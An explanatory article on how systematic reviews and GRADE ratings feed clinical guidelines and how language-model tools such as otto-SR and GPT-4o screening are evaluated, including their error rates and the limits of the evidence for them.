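# Keeping automated evidence synthesis trustworthy in clinical guideline production

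## How studies become clinical guidelines, and what language models now do in the process

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations for the care of people with a particular condition. Blood pressure targets and childhood vaccination schedules usually come from guidelines. Most guidelines are based on systematic reviews, which find, appraise and combine all the research on a defined question using a method fixed in advance. A guideline panel reads the review, considers how far to trust its results and decides what to recommend.

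Review teams have used software for parts of this work for years. More recently they have started using large language models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, which are AI systems trained on text to read and write language. These models now screen studies, extract data, judge study quality and draft summaries, all of which used to require a trained reader. Whether a panel can rely on the result depends on what happens at each step between the database search and the recommendation. An invented example about kidney stones, with invented numbers, illustrates these steps.

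### From a question to a pooled result

Suppose a panel wants to know whether adults who have had one kidney stone should take a daily tablet, drug A, to prevent another. Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues (2025) advise framing such a question in four parts: population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). Here the population is adults with one previous stone, the intervention is drug A and the comparison is a placebo. The outcomes are another painful stone within three years, serious side effects, and quality of life. The panel chooses these outcomes because they matter to patients, and does so before anyone has looked at the results.

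The review team writes a protocol with its inclusion criteria, and an information specialist turns the question into search strategies for several databases. The searches return 2,000 records. Reviewers then screen the records against the criteria, first by title and abstract, which leaves 40 articles, and then by full text, which leaves 12 trials. During data extraction, the team copies each trial's characteristics and results into a structured form, including the dose, the length of follow-up, and the number of people in each group who had another stone. The team also assesses each trial's risk of bias, the danger that its design or conduct has distorted its result. They check whether staff could foresee which patient would get the tablet, whether the people who assessed the outcome knew who had taken it, and how many participants dropped out.

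A meta-analysis then combines the 12 results statistically and gives the more precise trials more weight. If the pooled risk ratio is 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.94, people on drug A have three quarters of the risk of people on placebo. Reviewers make this useful to patients by multiplying the ratio by the risk without treatment. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) explains this method in the handbook of Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews. If 200 in 1,000 untreated people have another stone within three years, then 200 × 0.75 = 150 in 1,000 treated people will. That is 50 fewer per 1,000, with a confidence interval from 12 to 80 fewer. For people whose untreated risk is only 40 in 1,000, the same ratio means 10 fewer per 1,000.

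### GRADE: rating the certainty of evidence

Because the pooled figure doesn't show whether the 12 trials are reliable, most review teams use GRADE, a method for rating the certainty of evidence and moving from it to a recommendation. More than 110 organisations have adopted GRADE, including the World Health Organization, according to *Assessing the certainty of the evidence in systematic reviews* (Brignardello-Petersen and Guyatt, 2024). The paper defines certainty as confidence that the truth lies on one side of a stated threshold, or within a stated range. GRADE has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low.

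Randomised trials start at high. Observational studies, in which researchers compare people who happened to get a treatment with people who did not, start at low because the two groups may differ in ways that no statistical adjustment removes. Teams that use ROBINS-I, a detailed tool for assessing observational studies, start these studies at high instead, but Schünemann and colleagues expect the teams to take off two levels for the lack of randomisation, so both approaches should give the same rating. Reviewers look for five reasons to lower the starting level. They take off one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one.

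| Reason for rating down | What it refers to | How it could arise for drug A |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in the studies that supply the estimate | Staff knew in advance who would get the tablet |
| Inconsistency | Widely differing results with no explanation | Some trials show a large benefit, others none |
| Indirectness | Studies that do not quite match the question | Trials counted stones on scans, painful or not |
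| Imprecision | Few participants or events, wide confidence intervals | The benefit could be important or trivial |
| Publication bias | Results missing because they were unwelcome | All the trials are small and the manufacturer paid for them |

The rating can go up, usually only for observational studies, when the effect is large, when it increases with the amount of treatment (a dose-response gradient), or when any remaining bias would have worked against the observed result.

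Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence separately for each outcome, so one set of trials can yield several ratings. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of nine trials of compression stockings on long flights. The certainty is high for symptomless deep vein thrombosis. It is moderate for superficial vein thrombosis, because the confidence interval includes a small increase, and low for leg swelling, because the researchers had not validated their measure and the people scoring it knew who had worn stockings.

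The rating also depends on which claim the reviewers are rating. Brignardello-Petersen and Guyatt discuss a meta-analysis of six observational studies of breakfast cereal and death, with a pooled difference of 19 fewer deaths per 1,000 and an interval from 30 to 10 fewer. The interval supports a claim that cereal eaters die less often, but gives weaker support to a claim that the difference is important, if "important" means at least 15 fewer deaths per 1,000. Certainty is moderate for an association between cereal and fewer deaths, but very low for a causal effect. In the kidney stone review, the panel might set 20 fewer stones per 1,000 as the smallest benefit worth having. The interval of 12 to 80 fewer includes smaller benefits, so the reviewers would rate down once for imprecision, to moderate.

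Much of this is judgement, including the step from single studies to an overall rating. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), part of a series on the essentials of the method, has reviewers first class each study as low or high risk of bias. If high-risk studies dominate the pooled estimate, reviewers usually rate down the certainty of the evidence. If low-risk studies provide substantial evidence, reviewers compare their results with those of the high-risk studies. When the results are similar, they use all the studies and do not rate down. When the results differ importantly, they use only the low-risk studies. But there is no agreed threshold between low and high risk. In the paper's examples, one review team called a trial high-risk after a single bad item, another required two bad items out of seven, and a third required three out of eight.

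The starting levels also have exceptions. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy had no control group, which would normally mean very low certainty. But Guyatt and colleagues treat its figures for bowel perforation (0.85 per 1,000) and bleeding as high-certainty evidence, because these events hardly ever happen within a given month to people who have not had the procedure. Seeing this takes some medical knowledge, so Cochrane asks for two people to rate independently where possible and requires written reasons for every rating. Researchers have since tried to turn such judgements into explicit rules that software can apply, in a system named GRADErater.

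### From certainty to a recommendation

A review rates the certainty of the evidence for each outcome. The panel's overall rating is usually the lowest among the outcomes that are critical to the decision, as BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* describes. Suppose the evidence on serious side effects of drug A is low-certainty because there were few events and several trials recorded side effects carelessly. The overall certainty is then low, even though the evidence on stones is moderate-certainty.

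The panel works through an evidence-to-decision framework, a list of considerations for turning evidence into a recommendation. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) puts first the balance of benefits, harms and burdens, the certainty of the evidence, and patients' values and preferences. Costs, feasibility, acceptability and equity come second, and they matter most when a panel decides for a whole population. The panel then makes a strong or a conditional recommendation (older texts call the latter "weak"). A strong recommendation means the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable. According to the GRADE article *Going from evidence to recommendations*, it also means that most informed patients would make the same choice. When a recommendation is conditional, choices will vary and the doctor has to find out what the patient wants.

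Guyatt and colleagues generally reserve strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty. When certainty is low, they expect conditional recommendations except in special circumstances. An error in rating certainty therefore does the most damage at the boundary between low and moderate. With low certainty overall, the kidney stone panel would conditionally recommend drug A for people who are more concerned about another stone than about a poorly known risk.

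### How to score a screener

Researchers check whether a person or program does any of these steps well by comparing the answers with a reference standard, the set of answers they treat as correct. Suppose a program screens the 2,000 kidney stone records, of which 40 deserve a full reading.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program keeps | 36 | 84 | 120 |
| Program rejects | 4 | 1,876 | 1,880 |
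| Total | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of relevant records that the program finds, here 36 of 40, or 90%. Specificity is the share of irrelevant records that it rejects, here 1,876 of 1,960, or 96%. Precision is the share of kept records that are relevant, here 36 of 120, or 30%. The low precision only adds some reading time, since people will go through the 120 anyway. The four missed records matter more, because nobody looks at the 1,880 rejected records again. Overall accuracy is close to useless here, because a program that rejected everything would be right 98% of the time.

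The reference standard may also be unreliable. It is often the list of studies in a published review. If the original reviewers overlooked a trial and the program finds it, the program's score goes down.

### What the work costs, and how often people get it wrong

Reviewers want automation because reviews are slow. *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews* (Borah, Brown and colleagues, 2017) examined 195 completed reviews from an international register. The mean time from the registered start to publication was 67 weeks, with five authors on average. Searches returned between 27 and 92,020 records, and the median review included fewer than 1% of the records it found. These figures stop in 2014 and measure elapsed time, much of which the authors may have spent on other things. An older analysis that Borah and colleagues cite found that specialists at a private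 company needed a median of 1,110 hours per review. Reviews do not seem to have become much faster since. According to *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review*, reviews of animal studies took a median of 16.2 months to reach publication. They took 11.5 months to reach submission, although their authors had planned on 6.8.

Despite all that labour, around 15% of extracted items contain errors, most of them minor, such as rounding mistakes, according to Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026) in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*. Their source is *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* by Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), who found only six studies on the subject. In one of these, reviewers at three levels of experience got about 14 to 16% of items wrong and left out another 10 to 12%. The total was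 about a quarter of items, regardless of experience. Mathes and colleagues also give a figure of 50% for the share of reviews with at least one error.

The best direct support for 15% is a randomised trial, *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019), in which 26 pairs of extractors each worked on six articles under three arrangements. The error rate was 15% when two people extracted independently and then settled their differences, 16% when one extracted and the other verified, and 17% when verification was combined with software that linked each item to its place in the article. Independent extraction by two people took the most work but was only slightly more accurate. *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, an early report of the trial by Saldanha, Smith and colleagues, gives a median of 121 items per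 study, so 15% is about 18 errors in each. An error meant an omission or any departure from what two of the investigators had extracted, and some departures may have been defensible readings of an unclear article.

People also miss studies. In *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020) had participants on an online platform screen 100 abstracts each and compared their decisions with two published reviews. One person working alone had a sensitivity of about 87%.

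These errors usually don't matter much, on the evidence of one replication study. In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) repeated the searches, full-text screening, extraction and calculations of ten reviews. In about half of the repeated searches, the number of records differed from the original by more than 10%. Eight of the ten meta-analyses differed by more than 10% in their estimate or the width of their confidence interval, and five still did after the replication team corrected its own mistakes. But after those corrections, no result had changed direction or gained or lost statistical significance.

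This evidence has limits. Hamilton and colleagues chose small, well-reported reviews, and they note that their test does not account for changes in precision that could alter the certainty of the evidence. They also cite an earlier replication of reviews on irritable bowel syndrome, whose reviewers had missed 22 eligible trials and wrongly included 35. In that replication, 4 of 16 meta-analyses changed in statistical significance. Human work is therefore a fallible baseline, but much of its error is small and scattered and tends to cancel out in the pooled result. A program that makes the same mistake in every study would do more harm at the same error rate.

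### Reviews that never finish

A review that takes 67 weeks can be out of date when it is published. Cochrane once aimed to update its reviews every two years, but later moved to updating the most clinically important ones first, as Borah and colleagues note. A more ambitious approach is the living systematic review, in which the team keeps searching and continually updates the review as new studies appear. The panel for a living guideline likewise revisits individual recommendations when the evidence changes.

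Each update is small, so the team can't tell from one update whether automated screening works. A monthly search on kidney stones might return 60 records, including two relevant trials, and a screener's sensitivity on two trials can only be 0, 50 or 100%. The team has to pool results over many months or test the program on older records. A missed trial tends to stay missed, because the next search covers only new records.

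At every update, someone must also decide again whether the estimate, its certainty or the recommendation should change. An estimate near a threshold may cross it one month and cross back the next. If the people or programs making the judgement change between updates, the rating may change even when the evidence has not. Language models carry this risk because the supplier may replace a model between updates, and the sensitivity a team measured for the old model may not apply to the new one.

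### Where language models come in, and how their errors travel

Automation was common before language models. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 253 reviewers, health technology assessors and guideline developers, 89% of whom had used an automation tool, most often for screening. Many had also stopped using tools, and the main obstacle was not knowing how well a given tool performed. Language models have widened the range of tasks, and teams now use them to screen abstracts and full texts, extract data, judge risk of bias, propose GRADE ratings, and draft review summaries and the material that guideline panels read. Cochrane has written rules for these uses.

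An error at any of these points can reach the recommendation, though in different ways. Suppose a model rejects the abstract of a large trial in which drug A had no effect. The pooled benefit grows from 50 fewer stones per 1,000 to, say, 70, with an interval from 30 to 100. The whole interval is now above the panel's threshold of 20, so the reason for rating down the evidence disappears and its certainty rating rises from moderate to high.

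A classic mistake in extraction is to confuse the standard deviation, which describes how much patients differ, with the standard error, which describes how precisely a study has measured the average. In a trial with 100 patients per group, the standard error of each group's average is a tenth of the standard deviation. If a model records the standard error as the standard deviation, the trial appears ten times as precise as it was, and its weight in the simplest kind of meta-analysis grows a hundredfold. That one trial then outweighs the other eleven on quality of life. People make this mistake too. Mathes and colleagues give it as their example of the misinterpretations one statistician found when checking Cochrane reviews.

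A lenient judgement of risk of bias is harder to notice. If a model overlooks the careless recording of side effects, the certainty rating for that outcome rises from low to moderate, the overall certainty rises too, and a strong recommendation becomes possible. The last step, the summary, can misstate a correct rating by changing a single word. In a Cochrane table on probiotics that Schünemann and colleagues reproduce, a treatment "probably decreases" diarrhoea where certainty is moderate and "may decrease" it where certainty is low. A summary that drops the "may" overstates the certainty even if it leaves every number unchanged.

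### Fabricated and misweighted evidence

These failures are of two kinds, which call for different checks. Fabricated evidence is a reference, number or study that does not exist or never took place as described. In *Why evidence synthesis matters in the age of AI*, Soares-Weiser (2026), Cochrane's chief executive, mentions reports of chatbots producing nonexistent papers, made-up article identifiers and fictitious journals. Misweighted evidence is real evidence given more or less influence than its size and quality warrant. Examples are the overlooked null trial, the misplaced standard error and the missing "may". Soares-Weiser also warns that AI may not present the certainty of information accurately.

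A checker can often catch fabrication one item at a time, by looking for the cited article in the database and the extracted number in the article's table. These checks don't catch a trial that someone invented and published, because the article exists and its numbers match. An accurate extraction will then carry the invented data into the meta-analysis. Unreliable trials do get that far. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* identified 4,095 meta-analyses that included retracted trials. Of the 847 publications it found that had drawn on such trials, 324 came out after a journal had retracted at least one of them.

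Misweighting is harder to see because the trial may be real, the quotation accurate, and the reason given for the rating plausible. To notice it, a checker has to know what else the search found, how much each study contributed to the pooled estimate, and how a careful reviewer would have judged each study's flaws. Finding this out takes much of the work that automation was supposed to save.

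## otto-SR: twelve Cochrane reviews repeated by an automated system

otto-SR is a set of language models that work in sequence to screen studies and extract their data for systematic reviews. Christian Cao, a medical student at the University of Toronto, and colleagues there, at Harvard Medical School and elsewhere described it in a preprint in June 2025. They reported that it missed fewer studies than human reviewers and extracted data more accurately, and that they had used it to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews in two days. If they are right, the careful human work that guideline panels rely on is now the less accurate option.

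### What earlier chatbots did

Earlier results gave little reason to expect this. In *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, Clark, Barton and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 studies that compared chatbots with people on review tasks. Most tested some version of ChatGPT, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and a few tested Claude 2, Bing AI or Perplexity.

| Task | Error | Range | Median |
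|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Relevant studies missed | 68–96% | 91% |
| Screening | Relevant studies wrongly excluded | 1–83% | 28% |
| Screening | Irrelevant studies wrongly included | 0–29% | 10% |
| Data extraction | Items wrong | 4–31% | 14% |
| Risk of bias | Judgements wrong | 10–56% | 27% |

The tools performed worst at searching. In one study, people spent 644 minutes searching, while ChatGPT took 5 minutes and missed 95% of the relevant studies, and Perplexity took 57 minutes and missed 82%. The tools were much better at extraction, with a median error rate close to the roughly 15% typical of human extractors. Clark and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support using these tools without human involvement, though they might help people with tasks other than searching.

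Those models are now several generations old, and most of the studies tested only a single review or a convenience sample. Many of the evaluators already knew the right answers, or adjusted their prompts during the test to raise the score. The studies also usually treated human reviewers' decisions as the reference standard, so people had no errors by definition and a machine could at best match them. To show that a machine does better, researchers have to score both against a different standard. Cao's team did this by recruiting a new group of people and giving them the same work as the program.

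### How the system works

The team began with prompts for screening alone. The University of Toronto's *Researchers use AI to speed reviews of existing evidence* describes two techniques that improved them. The prompt has the model assess each inclusion criterion in turn before making an overall decision. It also gives the instructions both before and after the article, because models tend to overlook the middle of a long input. On ten published reviews, these prompts reached almost 98% sensitivity and 85% specificity from abstracts, and 96.5% sensitivity and 91% specificity from full texts. Cao said at the time that the aim was "an end-to-end solution for systematic reviews".

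otto-SR extends this to more of the process. According to a web page about the project, otto-SR's *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a team can run it with people in the loop or fully automatically. The 2025 version works as follows:

1. People search the databases and upload the citations in a standard file format.
2. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, converts the PDF of each article into Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and tables.
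3. A screening agent that uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reads the abstracts, and then the full texts.
4. An extraction agent that uses o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, copies the data from the included studies into a structured form.
5. A meta-analysis combines the extracted results.

Each step depends on the one before. If the conversion shifts a column in a results table, the extraction agent can record the wrong number even if it copies the converted table accurately. The scores below therefore apply only to this combination of models. All three models are now old, and a version built on current ones might well score higher, but someone would have to test it.

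### Four rounds of tests

The revised preprint, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, divides the validation into four phases. In the first two, "graduate-level" researchers did the same work as the system.

| Phase | Material | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Screening | 32,357 citations from 5 reviews | Sensitivity 96.7%, specificity 97.9% | Sensitivity 81.7%, specificity 98.1% |
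| 2. Data extraction | 4,495 data points from 495 studies in 7 reviews | 93.1% correct | 79.7% correct |
| 3. Risk of bias | 345 studies from 12 reviews | High agreement with the reference standard | No comparison group |
| 4. Repeating and updating | 146,276 citations for 12 Cochrane reviews | 114 eligible studies | 64 eligible studies (original authors) |

In phase 1 the correct answers were the decisions of the original review authors after full-text screening. By that standard, people missed about 18 of every 100 relevant studies and the system missed about three. Both rejected irrelevant records almost equally well. In a review like the kidney stone example, with 12 eligible trials, people would miss about two and the system would probably miss none. In phase 2 people got one data point in five wrong and the system got one in 14 wrong. Before phases 2 and 3 were scored, blinded adjudicators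 checked the original reviews' data and judgements, so the team did not assume the published versions were correct.

Phase 4 was closest to real use. The team took a whole issue of Cochrane reviews and tried to reproduce and update the main analysis of each. The system wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review, with an interquartile range (the middle half of the reviews) from 0 to 0.25. It also found a median of two studies per review that the review did not contain, with an interquartile range from 1 to 6.5. The additional studies were therefore spread unevenly, and half of the reviews account for at least three quarters of them.

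The published counts do not agree. An increase from 64 studies to 114 is 50 more, but Cao's *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025), another page about the project, reports that the system found all of the original 64 and 54 additional studies, which would make 118. The system may have found 54 new studies and only 60 of the original ones, which would make 114. That would fit the interquartile range for wrong exclusions, which implies that the system missed studies in a few reviews.

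### How three results changed

With the extra studies, two of the 12 meta-analyses became statistically significant and one lost its significance. A result is usually called significant when its 95% confidence interval excludes "no effect".

A result can become statistically significant even if the estimate hardly moves. The original reviews had about five eligible studies each, and the repeated reviews have nine or ten. Suppose five equally large trials give a pooled risk ratio of 0.80 with a confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.03. The interval includes 1, so the result is not significant. Adding four trials of the same size with the same average result leaves the ratio at 0.80 but narrows the interval to about 0.66 to 0.97, which makes the result significant. A significant result loses significance only if the added trials pull the estimate towards 1 or vary so much that the interval widens.

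Three changes in 12 is the same proportion as the 4 in 16 from the replication of irritable bowel reviews, which had also missed many trials. Otto-SR does not rate the certainty of the evidence, so its results don't establish that three recommendations ought to change. Extra trials could remove one reason for rating down the certainty by narrowing the confidence interval, but also add another if they are small and badly conducted. Somebody still has to make the GRADE judgements for the enlarged set of studies.

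### The people in phase 4

The first version of the abstract ended with the claim that language models "can autonomously conduct and update systematic reviews with superhuman performance". In the revised abstract, the developers wrote "high performance" instead. They also reported that two people reviewed every discrepancy before the team ran the meta-analyses on the system's output, which changes how phase 4 should be read.

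The human checking in phase 4 may have been a large job. If the specificity from phase 1 had carried over, the system would have kept about 2.1% of some 146,000 irrelevant citations, or roughly 3,000 records, alongside the 114 eligible studies. Graduate-level screeners with a specificity of 98.1% would have kept nearly as many. The system may actually have kept far fewer, since specificity varies from one review to the next. A meta-analysis can't use a list of mostly irrelevant records, but in phase 4 people checked the list first. They could also correct extraction errors, which affected about 7% of data points in phase 2.

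Phase 4 is therefore evidence about a program with two human checkers. It supports the view that such a team finds studies that a conventional review lacks. It doesn't show how the three results would have looked without the checkers, which is what matters to a panel deciding whether it can do without them. Comparing the raw and verified meta-analyses would show this.

### The argument that human-only work costs accuracy

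By the developers' figures, automation is less risky than human judgement, though review organisations tend to assume the opposite and expect automation to be justified. If two people following the standard procedure miss 18 of every 100 relevant studies and a program misses three, then reviews done by hand give the guideline panel less of the relevant evidence. If people also get three times as many data points wrong, the evidence they do provide is less reliable. A rule that only people may screen and extract would then protect nobody and would harm the patients whose treatment depends on the guideline.

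Delay makes the loss worse. According to the project's web pages, a conventional review takes more than 16 months and costs over $100,000, while otto-SR repeated 12 reviews in two days, which the developers equate with about 12 work-years. Cao told *Nature* that the team had updated one review in 20 minutes. At that speed, a living review could add new studies every week or even every day, and the panel could have a review that is both careful and current.

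The argument also applies to a less strict rule, that a person must confirm each of the machine's decisions. Confirmation improves the result only if the checker corrects more errors than they introduce. A checker who can overrule the program but is less accurate than it might make the review worse.

This is a serious argument, and a reply has to address the numbers, not just say that people should stay in charge. The developers' own phase 4 already weakens the case for removing people altogether. But the case against human-only work is much easier to make, because it requires only a real gap in accuracy that holds beyond these reviews.

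### Whether the gap is real

The size of otto-SR's lead over the human reviewers depends on who those reviewers were. They were graduate-level researchers, not an experienced Cochrane team with its own information specialist, and they did worse than people in other studies. The lone screeners whom Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues tested found about 87% of relevant abstracts. The extractors in the randomised trial of extraction methods got 15 to 17% of items wrong, against 20% here. The number of stages may explain some of the difference in screening, because a team that keeps 90% of relevant studies at the abstract stage and 90% of the remainder at full text ends up with 81%. Against the better human figures, otto-SR would still lead by about ten percentage points in screening and eight in extraction. These comparisons are rough because the studies used different material, but they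 suggest that weak comparators account for only part of the gap.

The reference standard for screening is a bigger problem. Phase 1 took it from published reviews, and phase 4 suggests that published reviews can miss many eligible studies. If so, the 96.7% sensitivity measures agreement with incomplete lists. The large number of citations doesn't help much, because sensitivity depends only on the relevant studies, which came from just five reviews.

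Two people agreed that the additional studies in phase 4 were eligible, which is the normal standard for inclusion in a review. But written criteria never settle every case, and the original authors may have seen some of these studies and excluded them for reasons that made sense to specialists. They would be the best judges of which studies they had overlooked. The total of 114 may also include studies that appeared after the original search, since the team was updating the reviews as well as repeating them. Only the missed studies are evidence of human error. In the first version of the abstract, the developers reported a median of two extra studies per review that were "likely missed by the original authors", a more modest finding than a doubling.

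The reviews were already public, so the models' training data may have included them and their lists of included studies. A model might then recall that a trial was included instead of judging its eligibility, an advantage the human comparators did not have. This could inflate the sensitivity in phase 1 and lower the number of wrong exclusions in phase 4. Memorisation is a poor explanation for the extra studies, which were not on the published lists. It probably also explains little of the extraction result, because the model is given the article, although published reviews do print some of the extracted numbers. A clean test would use reviews that were still unfinished when the models' training ended.

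The developers ran the evaluation themselves. That is normal for a first report, but it does not rule out the problems that Clark and colleagues found in earlier studies, especially the tuning of prompts on familiar material. Cao's team had refined its earlier screening prompts over several rounds on ten published reviews, and any overlap between those and the five reviews in phase 1 would make the system look better than it is. Cao also co-authored a broader study with Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, *Large language models for systematic reviews*, which found that researchers hardly ever report keeping their test records apart while they refine their prompts.

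### How much of a review it replaces

Justin Clark, the first author of the review of earlier chatbots, raised a different objection when the preprint appeared. He said the system "only does two of the big tasks of a review", according to an extract from *Nature*'s news report posted by the librarian Gary Price (2025). It did not design the review, search for studies, judge risk of bias, analyse the data or write up the results. The developers have since addressed part of this objection by adding the risk-of-bias phase. Clark expected software to add studies to existing reviews automatically within a couple of years, but thought a system that could produce a review from scratch would take longer.

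The objection matters most for the claim about time. Twelve work-years for 12 reviews is one year each, and that year covers the whole job, including the protocol, the search and the writing. The older figure of 1,110 hours per review comes to about seven months. Screening and extraction are a large part of either total, but not all of it. If the two days are the system's running time, the human checkers' hours must be added. The saving is surely still large, but smaller than in the headline comparison.

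In *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, a 2026 column in *Nature*, Cochrane's editor-in-chief reports that the other screening and extraction tools Cochrane had tried so far made each review take longer than it would have by hand, because both the tools and their users needed long training. The editor-in-chief also rejects the idea that machines can replace people in every methodological task, since specialists have to define the question and interpret the results. This doesn't refute otto-SR's scores, but it does show that a tool that is accurate on a finished review may not save time on a new one. In The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*, Ella Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy and research integrity, says that the evidence does not justify a "blanket roll-out" of any of these tools, but also that the present way of doing reviews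 is "not sustainable".

Outsiders have had little chance to check these claims. In May 2026 Cao presented the same screening, extraction and Cochrane results at the conference of ISPOR, a society for health economics and outcomes research. The abstract still describes the performance as "superhuman" but no longer contains the word "autonomously". The full study is still a preprint. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians, the tool had not yet been publicly released in 2026, though people could sign up for a preview.

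otto-SR was also a candidate for Cochrane's own trial of AI tools. Gartlehner, in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, a set of slides from 2026, lists it among nine shortlisted tools out of 48 submissions. It scored 7 out of 10 for alignment with the principles of responsible AI use that Cochrane and its partner organisations have adopted. One of the two tools that Cochrane finally chose scored 8 and the other 6. Cochrane had ruled out systems that carry out several tasks with no human oversight, so otto-SR presumably reached the shortlist on the strength of its human-in-the-loop mode. The choice says little about its accuracy, because Cochrane ranked the tools on information from their developers and had not yet tried them.

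## Screening new studies for a living review

The developers of otto-SR could compare its decisions with the lists published in finished reviews, but each search for a living review brings a small batch of records that nobody has screened. Homiar, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, tested whether a language model could do the first round of this screening. Their living review asks whether drugs that act on the brain's dopamine system relieve anhedonia, the loss of interest or pleasure, in people with depression.

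### GPT-4o and the anhedonia review

Reviewers had already screened the 12,984 records from the baseline search and the 501 records from two updates. The team used the reviewers' decisions as the reference standard for testing GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They ran the model in EPPI Reviewer, their usual screening software, and rewrote the inclusion criteria as eight true-or-false questions, most phrased as reasons for exclusion. The questions included whether the abstract does *not* report a study in humans and whether the participants have a diagnosis of schizophrenia.

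To refine the wording, the team drew records at random from the baseline search and kept them out of the later test. They began with 45 records and continued in batches of 200, adding extra relevant records to the first batch because these were rare. They tried each version on 50 records at a time and revised it until GPT-4o found every relevant one or further changes stopped helping. This used 1,045 records and took an estimated 30 to 40 hours. Some changes were very specific, such as naming two old antidepressants, phenelzine and imipramine, in the final version of the treatment question and mentioning chronic depression in the one about depression. Small slips matter in such prompts. In an intermediate version, as the paper prints it, the question meant to detect studies that are not randomised trials lacks the word "not", which would have rejected every eligible trial, though the final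 version includes it.

The team then ran the final prompts on the rest of the baseline search and on both updates.

| | Baseline (remainder) | Update 1 | Update 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 11,939 | 167 | 334 |
| Records finally included in the review | 60 | 1 | 2 |
| Of these, GPT-4o kept | 60 | 1 | 2 |
| Records people chose to read in full | 290 | 1 | 12 |
| Of these, GPT-4o kept | 265 | 1 | 7 |
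| Specificity | 89% | 87% | 92% |
| Reduction in records to screen by hand | 66% | 79% | 86% |

GPT-4o's sensitivity was 100% for the records that ended up in the review. For the records that people wanted to read in full, it was 91% in the baseline search and only 58% in the second update. This did not affect the review, because the records that GPT-4o rejected and people wanted to read all turned out to be ineligible. However, the 100% could overstate GPT-4o's sensitivity, because an eligible study that the human screeners had also rejected would not count as a miss.

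Homiar and colleagues had GPT-4o screen 73 included records ten times each. Its answers were stable, with only one wrong rejection in the 730 runs. The model had most trouble with very short abstracts, and the team recommends that a person screen any abstract below a minimum length.

In future updates, people would screen the records without abstracts, GPT-4o would remove most of the others, and people would check what it kept before reading full texts as usual. The time savings so far are all simulated, because people had already screened every record. Assuming two to five minutes per record, a range Homiar and colleagues take from earlier studies, GPT-4o would have saved 14 to 35 hours across the two updates. Counting updates alone, the time saved would match the time spent developing the prompts somewhere between the second and the sixth update. *Automated coding (using LLMs)*, the help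 page for the EPPI Reviewer software, still advises against using the feature in real reviews without formal testing first.

### How much three eligible studies can prove

The two updates contained three eligible studies, and GPT-4o found all three. A program that found only half of all eligible studies would still find all three one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). With 95% confidence, this result rules out only a sensitivity below about 37%.

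To show a sensitivity of at least 95% with the same confidence, a team needs 59 eligible studies with none missed. If the true sensitivity were exactly 95%, the chance of finding all 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. With one miss, the team would need 93 studies. The baseline test found 60 out of 60, one more than the minimum. The updates contained an average of 1.5 eligible studies each, so collecting another 59 would take about 40 updates.

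A program with 95% sensitivity is still likely to miss a study as a living review grows. If a review has 20 eligible studies and the program has a 95% chance of finding each, it has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of finding them all and a 64% chance of missing at least one. A living review with two eligible studies per update reaches 20 after ten updates. At each update the chance of a miss is only about 10%, so the team will usually see nothing wrong.

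Teams often check a random sample of the rejected records, but this can easily miss wrongly rejected studies when eligible studies are rare. Suppose a program rejects 10,000 records, and a reviewer reads 300 of them and finds none eligible. By a standard rule of thumb, the upper 95% limit for the share of eligible records is 3 divided by the sample size, here 1%, so the program could still have missed about 100 eligible records. If it had missed five, the reviewer would have to read about 4,500 rejected records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

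These calculations treat each study as independent of the others, which is optimistic. Several trials of one new drug may describe it in the same unfamiliar words, so a program that misses one may miss them all.

### Accuracy when almost everything is irrelevant

In the anhedonia review, a program that rejected all 11,939 baseline records would have been 99.5% accurate. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025) examined 29 papers for *LLM4SCREENLIT*, their recommendations for evaluating such programs. Seventeen papers still reported accuracy, and only seven of the 29 gave the full counts of right and wrong decisions. Five claimed savings in workload, but none of these accounted for the consequences of missing studies.

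In a reanalysis of earlier tests, one model had an accuracy of 96% but found none of the 172 relevant articles. The largest single example is a software engineering review with 9,695 articles, 515 of them relevant.

| Model | Accuracy | Relevant articles missed | Irrelevant articles kept | MCC | Weighted MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.4% | 326 | 213 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 226 | 331 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
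| GPT-4o | 81.7% | 30 | 1,743 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 21.5% | 10 | 7,598 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

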